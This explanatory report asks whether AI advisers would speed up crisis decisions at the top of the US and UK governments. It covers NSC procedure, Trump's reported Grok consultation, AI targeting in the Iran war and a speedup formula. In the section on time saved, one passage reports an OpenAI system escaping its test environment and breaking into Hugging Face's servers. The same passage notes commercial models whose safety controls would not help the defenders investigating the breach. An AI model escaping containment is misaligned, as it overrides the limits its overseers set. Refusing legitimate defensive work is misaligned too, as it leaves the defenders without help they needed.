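# How AI advisers could change the speed of crisis decisionmaking at the top of national security government

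## How are crisis decisions made at the top, and where would an AI adviser fit?

In a national security crisis, a handful of people at the top of a government have to respond to a serious threat quickly and with incomplete information. In the United States, the president makes the final decision. The National Security Council (NSC), which Congress created in 1947, is the president's forum for such decisions, and the committees and staff beneath it prepare them. AI systems can now read thousands of pages and draft possible responses in minutes, and researchers have begun to consider what would happen if such a system took part. An AI adviser gives assessments or options to senior decisionmakers or their staff but does not decide. Experts disagree about whether it would speed up the decision itself, since leaders also have to find out whether the advice is good.

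### What makes a crisis urgent

In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, the political scientist Hermann (1969) defined a crisis as a situation that threatens decisionmakers' most important goals, leaves them little time before it changes, and takes them by surprise. Later writers have often replaced surprise with uncertainty. *Crisis Management* (2014), an encyclopedia entry, lists a threat to core values, urgency, and a high degree of uncertainty. Both definitions rest on perception, so a situation is urgent if leaders believe they have little time.

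Surprise affects how fast leaders decide because it usually means nobody has a plan. General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, had proposed an airlift in early April 1948, before the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Soviet forces began to stop traffic on 24 June, and Clay called for flights to start the next day. Hermann expected leaders to decide faster in cases like this than in a true crisis, since they only have to adjust an existing plan.

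Decision time runs from the first warning of a crisis to the order that responds to it. The deadline is the last moment when a decision can still affect the outcome. Cutting decision time from four days to three matters little if the deadline is two weeks away, but a great deal if it is three and a half days away.

Crisis deadlines vary widely. The historical cases below come from Hermann, and the figures for a nuclear warning come from the US Congressional Research Service.

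| Case | What pressed on the decision | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of a nuclear missile attack | Missiles from Russia arrive in about 30 minutes, or half that from submarines near the coast | Under 10 minutes for the president, by some analysts' estimates |
| Berlin blockade, 1948 | Dwindling supplies in the city | A day to call for a temporary airlift, a month to commit to it |
| Korea, 1950 | The North Korean advance | Five days to send ground troops |
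| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Soviet missiles becoming ready to fire | A week to order a naval blockade |
| Suez, 1956 (Britain and France) | No fixed date | About three months from Egypt's seizure of the canal to the attack |

The Korean and Cuban figures start at the first meeting with the president, so the full decision time was a little longer.

The response to a nuclear warning bypasses the committees. The secretary of defense and senior officers join the president in an emergency conference, describe the attack and explain the options. The president picks from a book of prepared war plans, proves his identity with a code and sends the order. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, called this system "designed for speed and decisiveness" rather than debate.

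Even here, the deadline applies only if the president wants to launch before incoming warheads destroy American missiles or the means of commanding them. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that US policy also lets a president "ride out" the attack and answer with the forces that survive, which leaves more time to learn whether the warning was real. But waiting could mean a nuclear explosion on American soil. US policy reserves the launch decision for humans, and Dumbacher thinks AI is more likely to enter early warning, intelligence and planning systems, where she sees false information as the main danger.

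### One decision through the American system

A Chinese blockade of Taiwan is a useful scenario for following a crisis decision from start to finish. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, put this scenario to a workshop of technology and regional experts. The official rules for such decisions are in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a memorandum that President Trump issued on the first day of his second term.

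The first warning might be a satellite image of ships massing, an intercepted order or a call from an embassy. Watch officers in the White House Situation Room pass it to senior officials. The CIA, the other intelligence agencies and American diplomats then collect information on how many ships are at sea, what their orders are and what Beijing wants. Analysts turn the reports into an assessment of what is happening and what may come next. Treverton (2026), in *How the National Security Council typically functions*, recalls that the National Intelligence Council, which he chaired under President Obama, sent a steady stream of these assessments to the officials who debated policy.

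The drafting of options begins in the Policy Coordination Committees, where a member of the NSC staff chairs meetings of assistant secretaries from the departments. The Pentagon might propose escorting merchant ships, the State Department a quiet approach to Beijing, and the Treasury a package of sanctions. Each proposal becomes a course of action, meaning one option with its expected consequences. Much of the work is making the options fit together. In *The Purge*, Curlee (2026), the NSC's acting senior director for intelligence programs until her dismissal in April 2025, warns that if the Treasury designs sanctions without the CIA, it can ruin years of intelligence work overnight.

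The next level is the Deputies Committee, where the departments' second-ranking officials meet under the principal deputy national security adviser. They make sure an issue is ready for decision before cabinet members spend time on it. They also coordinate crisis management, according to the Belfer Center's *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)*. Treverton reports that deputies met daily during the Iraq wars of both Presidents Bush. The committee also gave State and Defense officials a place to argue about military solutions. When State Department colleagues wanted one, Treverton writes, a former under secretary of defense's usual reply was that it could be done, for 100,000 soldiers and $10 billion.

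The national security adviser chairs the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting. Under the 2025 rules, the committee reaches consensus only if every voting attendee backs the same option or formally abstains. Disputes go to the full NSC, where the president presides, hears the advice and decides. The order then goes through the secretary of defense, whom the administration now calls the secretary of war, to the military commander responsible for the region, and the NSC does not manage the operation.

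According to Adams-Smith (2026), a former deputy executive secretary of the NSC, the principle behind the tiers is that officials settle each question at the lowest level they can and send up only what they cannot resolve.

Several of these steps overlap. Intelligence collection continues throughout, and analysts revise their assessment while the departments draft options. Before anyone has chosen a course, the Pentagon can move ships, lawyers can review the legal basis for action, and diplomats can sound out allies. The meetings are harder to hold at the same time, because deputies need drafted options to test, principals need to know where their deputies disagreed, and the president can attend only one meeting at a time.

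The full sequence is also too slow for some deadlines. The 2025 rules give attendees three business days to dispute the minutes of a Principals Committee meeting, and some crises require a decision sooner than that. Hermann expected leaders in a crisis to ignore the usual procedures, to rely on analogies with past events because they lack fresh information, and to be more likely to overreact or underreact. For sensitive matters, recent presidents have also used "small groups" of principals or deputies instead of the full committees, according to the Belfer Center.

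Much of the formal decision process has gone unused since 2025. Curlee says that the NSC had shrunk to fewer than 50 policy experts by June of that year and that regular coordination among assistant secretaries has never resumed. She lost her job in the cuts and is hardly neutral, but Ynetnews' *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026), which relays a CNN investigation, also reports that the staff fell from about 200 to less than half that number. Two former officials acknowledged to CNN that a smaller council lets leaders act more quickly in a crisis. Officials also told CNN that a broader council could have examined more closely whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, the passage for about a fifth of the world's oil. Iran closed it after the United States and Israel began an air campaign in February 2026. The White House rejected the criticism and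 called the council "more effective and responsive to the President's priorities than ever before".

So decision time depends on how many people a president chooses to hear, as well as on how fast they work. The arrangement may shift again. In June, *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (Slattery, Pamuk and Landay, 2026) reported that staff changes could restore some of the NSC's former influence. In September, *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* (Curtis, 2026) reported that Rubio, previously the acting national security adviser, had been formally appointed to the post. He remains secretary of state.

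### Britain's COBR

Britain's best-known crisis forum is COBR (Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms), the name for both a suite of rooms in Whitehall and the cabinet committee that meets there. Under the UK government's crisis manual, *The Amber Book* (2025), officials notify the Cabinet Office of an incident, assess its scale and, if it is serious enough, activate COBR and set a daily schedule of meetings. Most emergencies never reach COBR, because local services or a single department can handle them. The manual separates "rapid onset" crises, which come with little or no notice, from "rising tide" crises, which give days, weeks or even months of warning.

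Attendance at COBR, the UK government's crisis committee, depends on the emergency, and the most senior minister in the room often chairs. According to the Institute for Government's *COBR (COBRA)*, the country's top civil servant chaired after the attacks of 11 September 2001 until ministers could get there, and the committee decided to close UK airspace at once. Ministers can get information from the National Situation Centre, a few corridors away. The BBC's *What happens inside the government's crisis room* gives a first-hand account of staff there laying one set of data over another, much of it live.

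COBR is only a rough counterpart of the NSC, since it deals with floods and epidemics as well as attacks. In Britain, ministers agree a response together and the Cabinet is the ultimate decision-making body, while NSC members advise the president, who may overrule them all. Meetings take up staff time in both countries. Andy Hayman, a former assistant commissioner of London's Metropolitan Police, complained that frequent COBR sessions could leave operational staff "running around servicing meetings".

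### What a language model does with a pile of reports

The AI adviser in current proposals is usually a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers train it to predict the next fragment of a word in an enormous body of text, adjusting its billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Further training rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The model also writes its reply one fragment at a time, based on the question, any documents that come with it and what it has written so far.

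Suppose an official gives the model two hundred reports on the Taiwan blockade and asks for a one-page summary. The model generates text that resembles a good summary of those reports. The result is very often accurate, but the procedure does not guarantee it. The model may drop the words "single source, unconfirmed", describe two ships as one, or supply a date that appears in none of the reports.

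When the official asks for options, the model combines the documents with patterns from the histories, strategy papers and news in its training data. It may well suggest escorts, sanctions and a back channel, along with something the staff had not thought of. It generates the expected consequences the same way, unless its developers have connected it to a simulation or a database. Many current systems can search files, run calculations and work through a problem at length before answering, which removes many errors. The remaining errors are written in the same fluent, confident prose as everything else, and busy readers judge partly by fluency whether an analyst knows the subject.

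### Three places for an AI adviser

An AI adviser could fit into the staff work below the leaders. Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued for this in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, written during the presidential transition of 2024–25. They complained that the NSC still ran on Word documents and PowerPoint attachments. They proposed adapting a language model to the records of past NSC meetings and decisions and using it alongside new intelligence. It would summarise old debates, draft questions for the departments and help produce a menu of options. Experts would still do the analysis. Several layers of officials can catch a mistake in this staff work before it reaches a principal, but the principal may never learn which sentences came from a machine.

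A president or minister can also consult an AI adviser directly, perhaps with no staff present. Adams-Smith counts the president's informal advisers as one of the four parts of the NSC system, useful as a sounding board as long as the formal process is strong. A private chatbot would belong to that group. It is the quickest of the arrangements to use, but it leaves the fewest people able to notice an error.

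The remaining possibility is an AI adviser that takes part in the meeting, which Chivvis and Kavanagh explored. They presented their experts with a hypothetical assistant that could propose courses of military action and explain the likely consequences. Everyone present hears the same advice and can challenge it immediately, but doing so takes up meeting time, the scarcest time in the process.

### Why choosing targets is a different problem

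Claims that AI speeds up military decisions often concern commanders. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, spoke of the speed and accuracy of "commanders' decisions" in a November 2023 statement quoted by Chivvis and Kavanagh. A commander choosing targets pursues an aim that someone else has already set, and orders and the law of armed conflict limit what the commander may strike. The same kinds of questions recur, such as whether an object is a missile launcher, who is near it, and which weapon will reach it. Results often come back within hours or days, so the military can build a record of how often an AI system was right.

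A president choosing whether to fight has much less to go on. The aim itself is in dispute. The outcome depends on how foreign leaders, allies, markets and voters behave over the following months, and the same choice never recurs, so nobody can compile a comparable record of how often an AI adviser is right. The war with Iran illustrates the difference between the two kinds of decision. Ynetnews reported that the Pentagon prioritized strikes on Iranian military targets over deterring a closure of the Strait of Hormuz. A source familiar with the discussions told CNN that once the bombing began, the carrier groups could have done nothing more to change Iran's calculation about closing the strait.

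## How much AI already reaches the people who decide?

The American military used AI for targeting in the war with Iran, but it is much harder to establish how much AI reaches a president or a cabinet. The public evidence consists of one anonymous account of a president questioning a chatbot, a few leaders' own statements, and official orders for agencies to adopt AI, which don't show how the agencies use it.

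### A chatbot in the Oval Office

During a meeting with Elon Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025, President Trump spent hours questioning Musk's chatbot, Grok, about his presidency and legacy. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME magazine profile, revealed the meeting ten months later. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he accused of smuggling drugs, and he asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok described Maduro as a dictator whom most of his people disliked, and predicted that many of them would be glad to see him go.

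The following month, Trump ordered the operation. American forces seized Maduro, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

The evidence for this is thin. The passage, reprinted in Goddard's *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (2026), is three short paragraphs long, and the account of the exchange comes from one unnamed witness. Bot Mutiny's *Before the Venezuela Raid, Trump Asked Musk's Grok How Venezuelans Would React* (2026) notes that the profile included no response about the exchange from the White House, Musk or his company xAI. An eyewitness account is better than hearsay, but without a transcript, outsiders cannot know whether the answer carried any warnings or how Trump worded the question, which can change a language model's answer a good deal.

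The story also grew as others repeated it. TIME's witness described a forecast of public opinion. By the end of the month, members of Congress wrote that Trump had sought Grok's advice on the operation, citing a TechCrunch headline in which Grok had reportedly "encouraged" him to capture Maduro. Agence France-Presse was more careful, reporting in *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

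The forecast was also easy, since any regional analyst could have told Trump that many people would welcome the fall of an unpopular ruler. A Deputies Committee would have asked whether the army would fight and who would govern afterwards. Grok's answer, as the official recalled it, covered neither point, and power passed to Maduro's own vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez. One correct answer is little evidence of how often such answers are right, but it seems to have impressed Trump greatly.

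A better-sourced example comes from Sweden, though it concerns everyday politics rather than a crisis. Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. His spokesman said he did not give them sensitive information.

### Congress asks for the chats

On 28 October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, wrote to Trump about the TIME report (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). They asked whether he had been seeking Grok's advice on his official duties. If so, they wrote, he had to preserve every prompt that he, his staff or his advisers in the Executive Office had submitted to a chatbot for official purposes, along with the responses. They named Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity.

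Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin argue that Trump's chatbot prompts and the responses are presidential records, which belong to the public under the Presidential Records Act of 1978. They also requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November. House Oversight Democrats' press release, *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump’s* (2026), lists the briefing's subjects as Trump's use of chatbots and the White House's policies for preserving, securing and monitoring the exchanges. Agence France-Presse reports that they also wanted to know what limits applied to entering classified information and whether outside companies could see the conversations.

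Raskin and Garcia objected that Trump had consulted a chatbot but not Congress before using force. To show that such systems make mistakes, they cited a deadly American strike on an Iranian school and a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship. The Korea Times notes that neither case establishes that Grok played a part in those military decisions.

The congressmen also worried about who can shape the advice. In July 2025, after Musk had Grok adjusted to be less "politically correct", it produced praise of Hitler and referred to itself as "MechaHitler". Musk also has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies. The letter quotes a report that Tesla earned $4.7 billion there in a single quarter, about 17 percent of its revenue. Nothing suggests that Musk, who owns the chatbot and was in the room, tampered with the answer on Venezuela. If anything, the answer went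 against those interests, since it gave Trump a reason to remove China's ally. But a developer can change how a model answers without its users noticing.

An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law, but what the law requires is in dispute. In April, the Justice Department concluded that the law requiring presidents to hand over their records is unconstitutional, according to Axios' *Trump's DOJ says he's not required to turn over official records* (2026). CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026), a statement by a watchdog group that is a party to the case, reports that a federal judge then ordered administration officials to follow the law and preserve text messages about their work. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that appeals judges have since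 pressed the government's lawyer to say where the president's authority over his papers ends. The appeals court does not seem to have ruled yet.

There also seems to be no public report that the November briefing took place. Raskin and Garcia may soon be able to insist on a briefing, because their party won the midterm elections a few days after the letter. Democrats gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. The two men would be in line to chair their committees, Cortellessa (2026) reported in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*.

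### Orders to put AI into staff work

AI can also reach leaders through the papers their staff prepare. In April 2026, Semafor reported that the CIA had produced its first intelligence report without a human author. Such a report enters the process early, and the assessment that reaches the Principals Committee may not show that AI wrote some of its source material.

The framework accompanying President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security addressed part of this problem by barring agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader. Trump rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). He also ordered officials to write a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, either of which could contain a similar rule.

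The Pentagon issued an AI Acceleration Strategy in January. Trump's June memorandum covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other security departments. In it, he tells them to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". They must also ensure that no company can switch off or materially alter a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use.

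Most of the practical orders came with deadlines of 90 or 120 days. These are the ones that matter most for staff work:

| What Trump ordered | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A policy governing AI in national security systems | 3 September |
| A plan for secure computing, including a range for testing AI if funds are available | 3 September |
| Faster purchasing of advanced models from several suppliers | 3 October |
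| The start of data and model sharing between agencies | 3 October |
| A training curriculum on using AI and on its limits | 3 October |
| Standard methods for testing and validating AI | 3 October |

Agencies therefore had to speed up their purchasing by the same day that the standard testing methods were due. The memorandum requires rigorous testing of the systems that agencies adopt, and it asks for systems that perform as required and keep working outside their intended conditions. But it does not require the standard methods to be ready before access widens. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing fast adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, is harsher and dismisses the memorandum's assurances about constitutional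 rights and privacy as "lip service".

Adopting AI faster does not necessarily make leaders decide faster. The memorandum sets no goal for how quickly they should decide and contains nothing about AI in NSC meetings. Under the memorandum, the national security adviser helps set up a reserve of outside AI experts, receives notice of exceptions to a contracting rule and reviews a strategy for managing AI risks, but is not described as using AI. The full text is public, so what Trump ordered is clear. But the text is weak evidence of how much AI output reaches him, because an analyst can use a new model every day without any of its output ending up in a paper that a principal reads.

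The testing range may matter more to senior leaders than its place in a list of technical tasks suggests. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) argues that failures in cyber defense are obvious because servers go down and logs fill with anomalies, whereas a planning system can present a wrong assessment of an adversary's options with high confidence, and nobody notices until the crisis it was supposed to help with. He wants the range to have named owners, firm deadlines and real authority over purchasing, and fears it could become another study. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which builds planning software for military commands, and he acknowledges the commercial interest. The risk of unnoticed errors applies equally to a course of action drafted by AI for the Deputies Committee, whose members would be testing the option without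 knowing how often the system had failed.

### A seat at the table

The United States has not publicly given an AI system a formal role in NSC meetings. The 2025 attendance rules list only officials, and the June memorandum does not change them. A principal could still consult a chatbot before a meeting, or an aide could do so during one.

The United Arab Emirates has gone further, at least in its announced plans. In June 2025, its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It was to analyze decisions as ministers made them and offer technical advice. This resembles the assistant that Chivvis and Kavanagh presented to their workshop, but the announcement concerned government policy in general. The announcement gave the system a formal role, but could not show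 how often ministers would follow its advice or whether they would consult it in a security crisis.

Albania's case is less relevant, though it sounds more dramatic. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. Its job was to oversee government tenders, not to advise leaders on war.

### Nobody has timed a decision

None of these reports measures decision time. The Venezuelan case comes closest, because Trump's question to Grok and his order were a few weeks apart. But Washington chose when to act, so there was no warning from which to measure the response. Trump may have settled on the raid before he asked Grok anything, in which case the answer only made him more comfortable with his choice. The answer may instead have sped up his decision or made no difference. To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator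 would need to know when Trump first considered the raid, what his advisers had told him by then and when he gave the order.

The chat records could supply part of that. If the system kept a full log, it would show the exact question and answer and the time of each. That would be far better evidence than an official's memory ten months later, but it would not show how long Trump would have taken without Grok.

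The only figure for time saved comes from a company's engineers. In July 2026, an OpenAI system escaped from its test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ondrejka writes that Hugging Face's security team used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. This took hours, and the company said it would usually take days. The first commercial models the team tried didn't help because their safety controls could not tell the defenders from an attacker, so the team used a Chinese model that it could run itself. The company's comparison covers only the investigation, and a government would still have had to decide how to respond.

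## What does AI make faster, and does that shorten the whole decision?

Much of any crisis decision is reading, comparing and writing, which AI can do in a small fraction of the time people need. In the Taiwan scenario, an AI adviser could merge two hundred reports into one assessment before a watch officer had read ten, and the departments could have draft options within the hour. A president might then meet a deadline they would otherwise have missed, or consider more alternatives before it. Supporters of this view can also point to a recent war in which the American military says AI saved enormous amounts of time.

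### The speed of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury. American planners used the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven puts drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in pictures, mark possible targets with a yellow box. On the same screen, an officer can select a target, compare nearby aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Language models, added later, let analysts question the data in plain English and ask for possible courses of action.

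The speed gains claimed for this system are large. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley (2026), said in his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee that his office's tools had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and cut the time needed to synchronize targeting across the Middle East command from weeks to hours. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, 13,000 in 38 days. Craig Jones, who studies military targeting, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of that speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI.

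Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analyzing it. If software takes over the assembling, a huge acceleration is quite believable.

But several of the published figures don't measure time. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That saved a lot of labor, but the small team did not outpace the large one. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that Maven's peak daily use of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, rose by 4,425 percent during the campaign. That figure measures how much more text the system handled, not whether anyone decided sooner. The Pentagon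 declined to give examples of what the activity produced.

Stanley's phrase "from days into seconds" does describe time, but he did not say which start and end points he meant. He is also hardly a neutral source, since his office runs Maven and wants to extend such tools to three million users.

Estimates of the earlier baseline also differ. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies a previous limit of about 100. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, described the opening assault as nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). By his comparison, the United States managed about half as much in 2003 without this software. CSIS and Cooper may be counting different things, because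 "scale" could refer to aircraft or bombs, but the gap between twofold and tenfold is still too wide to treat either number as AI's contribution. How much a military can hit in a day also depends on how many aircraft and weapons it has, and on the target lists that planners had ready before the war.

### Claude, Grok and the same 2,000 targets

When the war began, the language model inside Maven was Anthropic's Claude. The Washington Post attributed this to three people familiar with the system, in a story The News reprinted as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). According to The Decoder, which summarizes the Post and the Guardian, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. The government had broken with Anthropic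 days earlier over limits on military use of Claude, but the forces kept using it until they had a replacement.

In June, the government gave the credit to a different product, Grok, made by Musk's company xAI. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued xAI for running gas turbines without permits to power its data centers, and the government asked the court to dismiss the case. The Justice Department's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quotes a sworn declaration in which Stanley credited Grok, working through Maven, with enabling American forces to hit 2,000 separate targets with more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours.

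Stanley swore to this number in court, which gave him more reason to get it right than if he had given it at a conference. But he offered it to show that national security would suffer if xAI lost its electricity, so he also had reason to emphasize Grok's part. The passage includes no estimate of how long the strikes would have taken without Grok and no count of mistakes, and it does not separate Grok's contribution from the rest of Maven's. Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an Agence France-Presse report on the same declaration, credits the 2,000 targets to Maven.

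The dates make it even harder to assign credit. Bloomberg Government had reported more than 2,000 targets by 5 March, five days into the war, which closely matches Stanley's 96 hours. If he meant those opening days, Claude and Grok have both received credit for the same strikes.

Part of the declaration concerns work that resembles an NSC staff's. *Musk's Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran* (Fields, 2026) quotes Stanley's list of what Grok can do, including planning, synthesizing reports and "red-teaming", or arguing the enemy's side to find weak points in a plan. The published passages give no times for these tasks.

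### The clock started after the order

Decision time ends when the president gives the order. The figure of 1,000 targets in 24 hours counts from Trump's order, so it measures how quickly the military carried out his decision.

AI could still have affected his choice indirectly. If Jones is right that the opening assault was nearly impossible without AI, then Maven helped give the president an option that earlier presidents did not have. That would give a leader more options without changing how long he takes to decide.

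Stanley's one claim about the top of government is that Maven gives a shared view to everyone "from the forward-deployed operator to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs" and the president. A shared view could save the hours it takes for reports to move up the chain, and officials would not have to argue over whose map is current. In his statement, Stanley gives no figure for the time saved and does not say how often the president or his staff look at the system.

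The course of the Iran war after its opening weeks gives little support to the idea that fast targeting leads to a fast result. O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that by July Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces, and few oil tankers risked the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that the war revealed a need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture. A president deciding whether to start a war needs to look at least that far ahead, and Maven's record in finding and ranking targets is no evidence that it can provide such a view.

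### A presidential memo in four minutes

A small test by Alex de Waal, a Tufts University scholar of conflict, comes much closer to the work of an AI adviser. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, he describes asking Claude for the memo that a national security adviser might have sent before the war. He asked for 2,000 words on the possible outcomes of joining Israel in an attack that began by killing Iran's supreme leader, based only on public material dated 26 February 2026 or earlier. Claude wrote the memo in about four minutes.

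The memo is impressive. Claude wrote that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear. It set out four scenarios:

| Scenario in Claude's memo | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rapid political collapse in Iran | 10–15% |
| Prolonged regional war | 40–50% |
| Stalemate, with hardliners stronger than before | 35–45% |
| A deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards, as in Venezuela | Speculative, with no figure |

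Nine months later, Iran had closed the strait, the dead leader's son ruled the country, and the fighting continued. This outcome mixed the two scenarios Claude had rated most likely. Even in a reduced NSC, an aide with a chatbot could have written up the risk to the strait before the next meeting.

Still, de Waal ran his test after the war had begun, when he knew which questions had turned out to matter. His prompt already specified a joint attack, the killing of the supreme leader and a section on retaliation. He checked that all the sources were dated 26 February or earlier, but later information could still have influenced the text in some other way. The sources were public, whereas a real memo would draw on secret intelligence about Iran's missiles and on what Gulf governments were saying in private. The test also covered only one memo about one war.

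The four minutes cover only the time Claude took to write the memo. De Waal did not time a human author, nor does he say how long he spent checking the dates. A president reading at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute would need eight minutes to read the memo. Nobody had to agree to de Waal's memo or act on it, but inside the NSC system it would go to the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA, and officials at each would want changes.

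Claude's suggestions were sensible, but each would have taken someone several hours of work. Claude advised agreeing with Israel before the operation on whose target list to follow. It also recommended comparing the attack with covert sabotage, sanctions, new commitments to defend Israel and a new security arrangement for the Gulf.

### Forty-two minutes of human work

A 2017 test seems to give the cleanest comparison between people and machines. Merchant (2023), in *Congress to the intel community*, repeats a version of it from a book by the Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart. A computer and a human team both searched satellite images for Chinese surface-to-air missile sites. Both found 90 percent of them, but the computer took 42 minutes and the people took 80 times as long.

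*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017), a University of Missouri study, compared two ways of finding the sites in satellite images of an area of south-eastern China about the size of Portugal. In the first, three students searched the whole area by eye after an hour's briefing. They had several hundred hours' experience with satellite imagery but none with missile sites. In the second, a neural network scanned about 19.6 million small image tiles and flagged some 9,300, which another program grouped into about 2,100 candidate sites. Four novices then went through the candidates and picked out the real ones.

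Those four novices took an average of 42 minutes. They and the computer worked in sequence, and the published time covers only the human part. The search was about 81 times faster than the unaided one, which implies that the students working by eye took roughly 57 hours. Accuracy was nearly identical, at about 90 percent on the F1 score, which penalizes both missed sites and false alarms.

People still had to check the sites the machine picked out, but each check took little more than a second because missile sites tend to have a distinctive, easily recognized pattern of launch pads around a center. An official cannot check that quickly whether a naval escort would lead China to back down.

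The figure also leaves out the preparation. The researchers had first assembled and checked more than 2,200 known sites around the world, and they trained the network for the search on the Chinese ones. Leaders in a new crisis have no such collection of solved examples. Marcum and colleagues also point out that a single image often cannot show whether a site is active, because the missiles move around. In a Taiwan crisis, this method could locate the launch sites within an hour, but the president would need other intelligence to learn which ones held missiles and what Beijing meant to do with them.

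### What a faster step does to the total

A simple formula shows how much a faster step can shorten a whole decision. Let p be the share of the total time that goes into work AI can speed up, and let s be the number of times faster that work becomes. The new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

(1 − p) + p/s

Here 1 − p is the share of the time that AI does not shorten, and p/s is what remains of the share it does shorten. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

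For Cukor's analysts, p was 0.97. If Maven gathers the data ten times faster, their total time falls to 0.03 + 0.097, or about an eighth of the original. If gathering becomes instant, it falls to 3 percent. Targeting improved so much because nearly all the work was the kind software can take over.

Suppose a crisis decision takes 24 hours. Ten hours go into synthesizing reports and drafting options, so p is 10/24, or about 0.42. The other 14 go into collecting intelligence, consulting allies, holding meetings and waiting for the president. If each step has to wait for the one before it, an AI adviser that makes the synthesis and drafting five times faster cuts them to 2 hours and the whole decision to 16.

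| Speed of synthesis and drafting | Time they take | Whole decision | Added work that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 hours | 24 hours | None |
| 2 times faster | 5 hours | 19 hours | 5 hours |
| 5 times faster | 2 hours | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| 10 times faster | 1 hour | 15 hours | 9 hours |
| 50 times faster | 12 minutes | 14 hours 12 minutes | 9 hours 48 minutes |
| Instant | 0 | 14 hours | 10 hours |

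Saving eight hours out of 24 is worthwhile. If the deadline falls at hour 18, the president can meet it with the AI adviser but would miss it without one. But most of the time saved comes from the first fivefold speedup in drafting. Going from five times faster to fifty times faster saves less than two more hours, and even instant drafting would leave 14 hours of other work. Once drafting takes minutes, a better model may improve the advice but can hardly make it arrive sooner.

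The last column matters most to the dispute over AI advisers. If using the AI adds more than 8 hours of checking and discussion to the five-times-faster process, the decision takes longer than it did before. The 8 hours are elapsed time, so ten officials who question the AI's advice together for an hour add one hour to the total, not ten.

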